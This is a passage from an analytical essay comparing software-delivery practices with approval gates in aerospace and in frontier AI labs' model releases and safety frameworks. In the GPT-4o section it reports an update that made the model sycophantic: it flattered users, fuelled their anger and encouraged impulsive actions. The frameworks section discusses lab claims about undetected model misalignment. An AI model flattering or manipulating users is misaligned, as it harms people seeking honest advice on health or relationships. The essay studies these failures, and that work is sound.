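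The change fail rate, the measure that matters most for the finding on approval, has been the most troublesome. Harvey (2026) reports in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that it did not correlate significantly with the other three measures in 2014, so DORA left it out of that year's definition of performance. The 2014 survey supplied more than 9,200 of the responses, according to Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014). *Accelerate* reports failure rates in wide bands. The lowest runs from 0 to 15% and includes both of the FCA's figures, 1.6% and 3.8%. If respondents gave only a band, a board could halve a typical bank's failures without any visible effect on the result.

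DORA's later surveys use narrower bands, starting with 0–2%, but the answers still look very different from the FCA's records. In 2025 nearly two-thirds of respondents put their fail rate above 8%. Some of the gap must come from definitions, because DORA counts a small repair as a failure, while a bank may never log it as an incident. Even so, it is hard to know what a null result on such a measure implies about a bank.

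Selection could also hide a real benefit. Suppose companies with old, tangled systems would see 12% of their changes fail without a board, and companies with modern systems see 8%. If only the first group keeps boards, and the boards prevent a third of the failures, both groups will report 8% and the survey will find no correlation between boards and failures. This is plausible, because DORA observes that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals. The bias may also run the other way. If cautious companies keep boards and also test more thoroughly, the boards will appear to prevent failures that the testing prevented.

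DORA's researchers have several replies. Forsgren and colleagues say they avoided fishing for correlations by taking each hypothesis from existing theory before testing it. They also say that companies will not sacrifice profits to serve as control groups. The 2019 survey tested whether larger batches explained the association, as well as testing the association itself. DORA has also corrected faulty measures. Until 2023, its measure of the time to restore service included outages that no change had caused, such as a data centre failure. DORA then narrowed the question to failed deployments.

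These are reasonable replies, and the results have been fairly consistent over the years, but a flaw common to all the surveys would also produce consistent results. The programmer Martin Fowler, who wrote a foreword to *Accelerate* and admires the work, made the same point and wanted other teams to confirm the findings with different methods. He added that the findings matched his own advocacy uncomfortably well. Humble, too, was studying a method that he had helped to name. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, found that firms with more automation and less rigid approval rated their change management as more effective. These are also self-ratings, and Puppet had long promoted DevOps.

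The 2025 report again calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. Nearly 40% of its respondents belonged to groups that scored well on both. Another 15%, in a group DORA calls "stable and methodical", released slowly and had stable systems, good products and little burnout. These results suggest that a service can be stable whether its team releases quickly or slowly.

The surveys are least informative about catastrophes. They measure how often changes fail and how long recovery takes, but not how much damage each failure does. Knight Capital's disaster lasted about 45 minutes, which would have put it in the fastest category for restoring service in DORA's survey, "less than one hour". If a company makes 1,000 changes a year and its approval board stops one ruinous change every 20 years, the board lowers the failure rate by 0.005 percentage points, which is too little for any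 survey to detect, even if stopping that change saved the company.

Failure rates also understate how serious failed changes are. In the FCA's data, changes caused 7.4% of the incidents that affected customers but 24% of those that firms classed as high severity. Where R could be enormous, a null result on ordinary failures is therefore weak evidence about whether a board is worth having. Judging approval by the number of failures it prevents is sensible for a routine website, where R is small.

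### AI-written code

From its 2024 survey, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability, a result that does not fit easily with its main thesis. DORA's measure of instability now combines the change fail rate with the share of deployments that a team makes only to fix bugs users have encountered.

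In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, 90% used AI at work. The link between AI use and throughput had turned positive, with heavier users reporting faster delivery. They also reported better products and code. But the analyst firm RedMonk (2025) noted that AI use was still linked to instability. Speed and instability were therefore both higher among heavier users, which is the trade-off that DORA elsewhere calls a myth.

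DORA found that unstable delivery still went with worse products and more burnout, and saw no sign that AI use weakened this association. It tested for this because instability might matter less if teams could use AI to repair faults as fast as they create them. DORA's preferred explanation is that teams have adapted to AI's speed before their testing and other safeguards have caught up. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that this was to be expected as a technology matures, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

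The explanation is plausible, but the survey cannot confirm it. The data come from June and July 2025, when 61% of respondents never used AI in agent mode, where it changes code without direct oversight. The results therefore mostly describe people using chatbots and code completion.

More AI-written code would make a central board even less practical, but it would also strain peer review, DORA's main alternative. Teammates have limited time for review, and DORA's report warns that developers now have to assess code that looks remarkably like correct code. As AI writes more code, the case for light approval depends more on automated tests and canaries.

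## How frontier labs release and update models

Most frontier labs run their best models on servers that they or their cloud partners control, so they can use nearly all of a web company's release tools. They call many of their releases "staged" or "phased", but those terms refer to three different practices.

### Three meanings of "staged"

OpenAI made the term "staged release" familiar in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company worried about malicious uses, so it withheld the full model at first and published the weights of four versions of increasing size over nine months. The first, in February, had 124 million parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. This limited how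 capable a model the public could use at each stage. Between releases, OpenAI watched for problems and helped researchers train programs that detect machine-written text. It could delay the next version if needed, but it could not withdraw earlier ones because anyone could download them.

In a staged rollout, by contrast, every user who receives the change gets the same version, and the share of users who receive it grows over time. Labs update models on their own servers this way. If they choose the first users at random, those users serve the same purpose as the canary in the online shop example.

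Under vetted access, a lab first gives a model to users it has chosen based on who they are. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers had similar tools.

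In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. In October, it opened three tiers of access to security professionals, who must apply.

Anthropic staged its safeguards separately from the model. It planned to test new ones on a forthcoming, lower-risk Opus model and refine them there before using them on anything as capable as Mythos. By November 2026 it was selling one underlying model under two names, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, while the general public gets Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit work in risky areas. This is close to a feature flag that turns functions on or off depending on who the customer is.

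Staged rollouts and vetted access protect against different risks. Releasing a model to a random 1% of users still gives it to about 1% of the people who want to misuse it, and one of them may be enough to do great damage. Vetting aims to exclude all of them, but vetted users are a poor sample for testing safeguards. Reports from companies that defend software show how useful a model is for defence, but provide little evidence of how well its safeguards would withstand criminals. Anthropic's plan to test the safeguards on a weaker public model was a sensible way around this problem, although a weaker model may also attract less determined attackers.

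Labs sometimes use both continuous delivery and phase gates for one release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations and was due to reach paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) called this rollout "phased" and compared it to the restricted release of Mythos, though Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol a limited preview in June 2026 under an arrangement with the US government, but argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend against cyberattacks.

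### Iterative deployment

OpenAI justifies releasing models early and often with a doctrine it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early 2025, starts from a change in the company's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with more caution than they deserved, which is how OpenAI now describes its handling of GPT-2. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

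Releasing models gradually is meant to improve safety by letting the lab learn how people use and misuse a model and by giving society time to adapt. OpenAI also lists the benefits to users as a separate reason. It says some future models may be too risky for general release, and suggests limiting those to trusted users or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

Much of this resembles Timothy Fitz's approach at IMVU. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) applies his argument about test suites to models. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so a lab must combine testing before release with close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back.

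However, a canary release tests the version that the company is about to give everyone, while iterative deployment also uses experience with current models as evidence about future ones, which may have new abilities and come from a different training method. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Iterative deployment is also meant to give society time to adapt, which has no real counterpart in continuous delivery. Web companies release small changes partly so that customers will hardly notice them, whereas OpenAI wants the public to notice what AI can do and prepare for further advances.

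*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports critics' objections to different parts of the doctrine. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, warned that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before the lab has dealt with them. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the doctrine an excuse for releasing systems without first testing them properly in isolation. This overstates the policy, since OpenAI also commits to evaluations before release, but Marcus may have been judging the company more by its conduct.

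Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the post but disputed its account of GPT-2. He had worked on that release and said that nobody had based it on an expected jump to AGI. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, which was already iterative deployment. He worried more that the new account placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay, so that without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger the company would "just keep shipping".

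A phase gate stops a project by default, while a deployment pipeline lets a change through. The pipeline's default makes sense for a change to delivery charges, and Brundage was asking whether it also makes sense for advanced AI.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, objected that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time, but some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from those before them.

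### How often the labs release

The labs now meet the first half of Trager's condition much better than in 2025. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and September 22. Together the two labs released one every 19 days, compared with one every 73 days in 2023. Anthropic released one about every 33 days and OpenAI about every 44. Anthropic's average gap between models fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second.

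Google's releases were less even. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted in early September that the company had kept releasing smaller, cheaper models rapidly while a flagship promised for June was still in testing. Google then caught up, releasing Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 as its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis said in the headline of its review that Google was continuing to accelerate.

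Releasing a new model every month is still slow by web software standards, but the programs around a model change much faster. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, went from version 2.1.101 to 2.1.116 in ten days in April 2026, according to dates in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

The second half of Trager's condition, that each change should be minor, does not follow from the first. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the beginning of September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Between the two versions, scores rose from 27.6% to 64.9% on a test of simulated robot control and from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work. Benchmark scores don't measure how differently a model will behave with ordinary users, but they show that a lab can release often and still change a great deal each time. This is possible because research has sped up.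 In software, shorter intervals usually mean smaller changes, since a team can write only so much code in a day.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented test of continuous delivery on a model began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which is more serious when people ask about their health or relationships.

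OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, its researchers tested many minor adjustments separately, combined those that worked into one model and put that model through a review with four main parts:

- Offline evaluations, which are automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness.
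- Spot checks, in which experienced staff talk with the model at length to see whether anything feels wrong. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch but dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception existed too, but OpenAI used them more to track progress than to stop a release.
- An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of other users.

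The offline evaluations looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI had discussed this risk for some time but had no test for it in the release process.

The company therefore had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good metrics. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. On May 2, the programmer Simon Willison compared the company's account to a good report on a software outage. He thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). The burden of proof, which Brundage had complained about only seven weeks before the launch, fell on the testers, and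 their unease was not enough to justify a delay.

The rollout took two days and reached everyone on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

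Rollback worked reasonably well, and a quick partial fix in the system prompt helped. The gradual rollout gave much less protection because it reached all users about two days before OpenAI understood the problem. A longer pause at a small share of users would have limited the harm only if someone had recognised the fault during it, and the A/B test had already shown the update to a small group without raising an alarm. Testing on more users would probably not have helped, since even 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have been half a million people. The test measured whether people liked the model, and because many people like flattery, it was unlikely to reveal the fault.

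#### Whether the change was small and separable

The first premise of the case for light approval is that changes are small and a team can separate them. OpenAI had considered this update fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. It included changes to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when researchers tested it alone.

The sycophancy seems to have come from several changes combined. During this kind of training, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which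 had been limiting sycophancy. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, may have made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI described this explanation as its belief and did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

An advocate of continuous delivery could fairly reply that OpenAI broke the rules by putting several changes into one release, which Humble and Farley warn against. If OpenAI had released them one at a time, the model might have become sycophantic after the second or third, and the engineers would have known which change to investigate first.

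That reply is stronger for ordinary code than for models, because separating a model's ingredients takes much more work. To remove a reward signal, researchers have to repeat the training without it and evaluate the resulting model. They cannot take the signal out of a model already in use, so OpenAI had to withdraw the whole update, including whatever was good in it. More importantly, smaller steps would have made the fault easier to trace but no easier to notice, because none of the launch tests checked for it.

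OpenAI likewise concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination (confidently stating things that are false), deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from indirect measures or testers' impressions and A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and in some cases to add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback. Anthropic similarly lets selected companies try a model early. One of them, bolt.new, says in Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* that it keeps its testers from sharing first impressions so that they don't bias each other.

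OpenAI responded to a failure of continuous delivery by adding an explicit approval step that can block a release, which is close to a phase gate. It did not say who would decide or what evidence would be enough.

### Faults in the service around the model

A lab can also make a model worse without retraining it. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes a decline in the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025 to three faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

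The first fault appeared on August 5 and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to read much longer texts. At first, it misrouted only about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic across its servers greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. After one request was misrouted, the same user's later requests were likely to go to the same wrong server, so some people had much worse service than the average suggests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

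The second fault, from August 25, was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips. It occasionally made the model choose words or characters that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third arose when new code for choosing each next word triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. This bug sometimes excluded the most probable word. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, which also masked the deeper bug. When they removed the workaround in August, believing they had fixed the cause, the bug began to affect answers, much as a new change at Knight Capital had activated the old Power Peg fault.

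Anthropic was slow to detect the faults. For 24 days, the first one affected about as much traffic as a typical canary would, but it triggered no alarm. Anthropic's evaluations missed the damage, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look random. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. When complaints rose on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change. Anthropic's incident log *Model output quality* (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* both show that user reports eventually led the company to the faults.

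Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes an outside programmer who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are quick checks of a program's individual parts. On this view, Anthropic was relying on tests of the model to find faults that ordinary software tests should have caught.

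Something similar happened in spring 2026, this time with changes that were clearly small. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude's default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it respond faster. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of Claude's messages. Human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug. Anthropic had tested the prompt instruction internally for weeks.

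Engineers could reverse each of the three changes separately. They removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and found that the new instruction had caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The premise that changes are small and separable therefore held, at least once the engineers knew where to look. Before that, the changes together had looked like a vague general decline because they affected different users at different times.

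| Change or fault | Live from | Fixed or withdrawn from | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | April 24, 2025 | April 28, 2025 | 4 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 30 |
| Wrong setting on AI chips | August 25, 2025 | September 2, 2025 | 8 |
| Compiler bug, in the model Haiku 3.5 | August 25, 2025 | September 4, 2025 | 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 34 |
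| Repeated clearing of old reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10, 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 4 |

Netflix's sequential test took 11 seconds to detect videos that would not play. The faults in the table lasted between four days and five weeks. Withdrawing a retrained model took no longer than removing two sentences from a prompt, and how obvious the fault was mattered more. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the labs, since companies write long public accounts of the faults they caught late and seldom mention those they caught in minutes. One of the seven faults, the reduction in reasoning, was a deliberate choice that Anthropic reversed after complaints. Still, t in the formula for expected loss can evidently be thousands of times larger for a subtle decline in a model's answers than for a video that fails to start.

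Anthropic's remedies in 2026 included gradual rollouts and "soak periods" for any change that might make Claude less capable. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before it is released more widely. Both practices are standard in continuous delivery, and Anthropic was still adding them, which suggests that the labs have adopted the method less fully than their use of its terms implies.

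### Why the labs work like software companies

The simplest explanation is that the labs' products are web services. OpenAI's releases of GPT-2 and GPT-4o offer a rough comparison. OpenAI gave away GPT-2's weights, so it had no traffic to divide and nothing to roll back, and it staged the release by model size. Six years later, with GPT-4o on its own servers, it used an A/B test, a prompt change and a rollback. Once a model runs on a server, the tools for releasing server software are available and easy to use. Anthropic has described its own process in these terms, and says that the names and purposes of its development stages would not look alien to a developer from a more traditional organisation.

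Staff background probably matters too, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic has a head of reliability, Todd Underwood, who apologised publicly for the faults of summer 2025. Any large web company might have the same post, but a job title is weak evidence of where people learned their habits. There seems to be no published count of how many people who run releases at the labs came from web companies, or from fields that use gates, such as aviation and medicine. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the labs' practices come from inherited habit or from a sensible choice of available tools.

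Market pressure is better documented. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that "we're all" speeding up, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026). He attributed part of that month's rush to people returning from summer holidays. The same report describes labs competing for customers' budgets, and Anthropic and OpenAI preparing to sell shares to the public. Customers reward speed by switching to new models quickly. On the web hosting company Vercel, models have a half-life of six weeks and most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old, according to Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026). A lab that waits two months for approval could miss much of a model's useful life.

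Analysts also notice delays. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) remarked that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace. The Israeli journalist קאהאן (2026) pointed out in *פחות משבועיים אחרי שקראו להאט* that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on September 22, less than two weeks after calling for the AI race to slow down.

But competition explains the labs' speed better than it explains their methods. Drug companies also lose money while they wait, yet they go through formal approval because the law requires it. Labs also sometimes delay or limit releases despite competitive pressure. Google kept its flagship in testing for months after the promised date while a rival's executive mocked it in public, OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra's release for more safety tests, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. Releases are also accelerating partly because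 the labs are getting better at producing models. According to Anthropic figures relayed by 新智元, Claude could take the lead on 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

The labs have also borrowed from industries other than software. OpenAI says it takes the idea of layered defences from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles, where an accident can happen only if several separate protections all fail. Those industries combine the layers with formal decisions about whether a system may operate at all.

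## Aerospace gates and the gates in AI safety frameworks

NASA mostly judges its own projects, and decides at each gate whether to continue with them. Civil aviation authorities, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), judge aircraft that other organisations build, and no airline may carry passengers on a new type until the authority approves it. The frontier labs' safety frameworks resemble both kinds of gate in some respects, but the labs write and apply the frameworks themselves, and can rewrite them.

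### NASA's decision points

The phases of a NASA space flight project run from Pre-Phase A to Phase F, and each Key Decision Point takes the letter of the phase that follows it. The most important is usually Key Decision Point C, because passing it commits NASA to building a spacecraft that so far has only a preliminary design.

Technical reviews come before the decision, and each has two lists of criteria. Entrance criteria are what the team must have ready before the review starts. For the preliminary design review, they include a design for each subsystem, a risk analysis and an updated cost and schedule. Success criteria are what the reviewers must agree on by the end, such as that the design is expected to meet its requirements at an acceptable risk. NASA also expects the team to have shown by this review that any new technology works in conditions like those of the mission.

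A standing review board of experts from outside the project assesses the evidence and reports to the decision authority. For the largest and riskiest projects, that authority is NASA's associate administrator, and for smaller ones it is the head of the directorate that runs the mission. The decision authority records the decision and any conditions in a signed memorandum. At point C, NASA also commits to a cost and a launch date. If development costs then grow by more than 15%, or the launch slips by six months or more, NASA must notify Congress.

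NASA project managers cannot waive safety requirements on their own. Engineering and safety staff, who have a separate chain of command called technical authority, must agree to the waiver and can take a disagreement up to NASA's administrator.

NASA's reviews have kept some faulty spacecraft from launching. In December 2015 it called off the launch of InSight, a Mars lander due to leave three months later, because the vacuum container around its main instrument leaked. Nobody could have repaired the leak on Mars. Mars and Earth line up for a launch only about every 26 months, so the delay cost roughly $150 million. InSight left in May 2018 and recorded marsquakes for four years.

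The space shuttle Challenger disaster shows that a gate can remain in place but become ineffective when it is routinely waived. In 1985, after hot gas damaged the rubber seals in a booster rocket, a NASA manager placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last in January 1986, when a seal failed and seven astronauts died. The presidential commission found that NASA's senior managers had not been required to consider these waivers. Google's engineers worried that their canary software could similarly learn to treat a failing check as normal.

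### Severity and rigour in aircraft certification

To sell a new airliner in the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show it has met them. The manufacturer then files analyses and test results, and the FAA issues the certificate if it is satisfied. The required rigour depends on what would happen if a part of the aircraft failed.

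| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives for the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
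| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the accident record. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, giving each one in a billion flight hours. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, be able to cause a catastrophe.

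No test could confirm such a figure directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. For hardware, engineers calculate it by combining the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

That calculation doesn't work for software, since two copies of a program contain the same mistakes and will fail together. The industry's standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, therefore sets objectives for how a manufacturer develops and checks the program, rather than a failure rate. At level A, the manufacturer must trace the code back to written requirements, and for 30 of the 71 objectives someone other than the developer must do the checking. If a level A program lets the engines reverse their thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests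 must show that each condition can block the action by itself. The manufacturer files a plan at the start and a summary of its results at the end, and the FAA can inspect the work in between.

Airlines that fly certified aircraft have an excellent safety record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. Certification contributed to this record, along with pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and the investigation of earlier crashes, but nobody can say precisely how much each contributed.

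### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, five years after Boeing applied. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In both cases, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by adjusting the tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS acted only when two different kinds of sensor indicated a problem, and it moved the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, let it move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and made it rely on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down again each time the pilots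 pulled it up.

Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the middle of five categories, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share that finding with the FAA, according to a US House committee's final report of September 2020. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that could fail because of one broken sensor. The detailed software checks did not catch the problem because MCAS did what its specification required.

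The FAA was in a poor position to notice the error. It had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, and by late 2016 they were managing 79 of the 91 certification plans. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the revised MCAS. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual at Boeing's request. Boeing had a commercial reason to make the MAX seem familiar, because it had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

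After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It grounded the fleet three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months.

A gate of this kind depends on someone rating the danger correctly and telling the authority when the design changes. The AI labs' frameworks also begin with a danger rating, which the lab assigns.

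### What the labs' frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. The companies rate what a whole model can do, whereas an aircraft manufacturer rates the failure of each part.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still seems to be the current version, although OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise it. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it could open up an unprecedented new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. OpenAI defines severe harm as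 the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's staff file two reports for a model that may cross a threshold. The Capabilities Report gives results from automated tests. Because an attacker might find a way around the model's refusals, these tests use a version that rarely refuses requests. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

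OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this wording would fit any level of danger and so conveys very little. The objection is fair, particularly when the wording is compared with aviation's 71 objectives for level A software. But aviation wrote its objectives after decades of building such software, and a detailed list for AI might only create false confidence. Anthropic stopped listing the controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid.

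Anthropic has moved further from a gate on each release. It had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, but it replaced that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi replied that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals but does not treat them as hard commitments, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out.

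Anthropic now presents its main evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all of its public models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

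Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misalignment (models pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) as a series of claims. It claims that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which Anthropic has failed to notice, is "very unlikely", and that if it did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Outsiders can challenge this argument step by step, which a list of test scores would not allow. But an aviation regulator would want a number for "very unlikely", and no accident record exists from which to calculate one.

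Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and since April 2026 it has also used Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. Its risk assessments end with an explicit decision by Google's internal governance bodies on whether the risk is acceptable. It applies some safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

| | Civil aircraft | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
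|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the requirements | Severity of each failure | High or Critical capability | Four thresholds of capability or use | Critical Capability Levels |
| Evidence | Safety analyses, tests, software records | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports | Risk assessments and safety arguments |
| Who decides | FAA | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
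| Who can relax the rules | FAA, through a formal process | Chief executive or delegate, subject to the board | Board, on a proposal from the two officers | Google |
| Outside check | FAA, before service begins | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks them necessary | Outside review of some Risk Reports | Outside tests if Google thinks them necessary |

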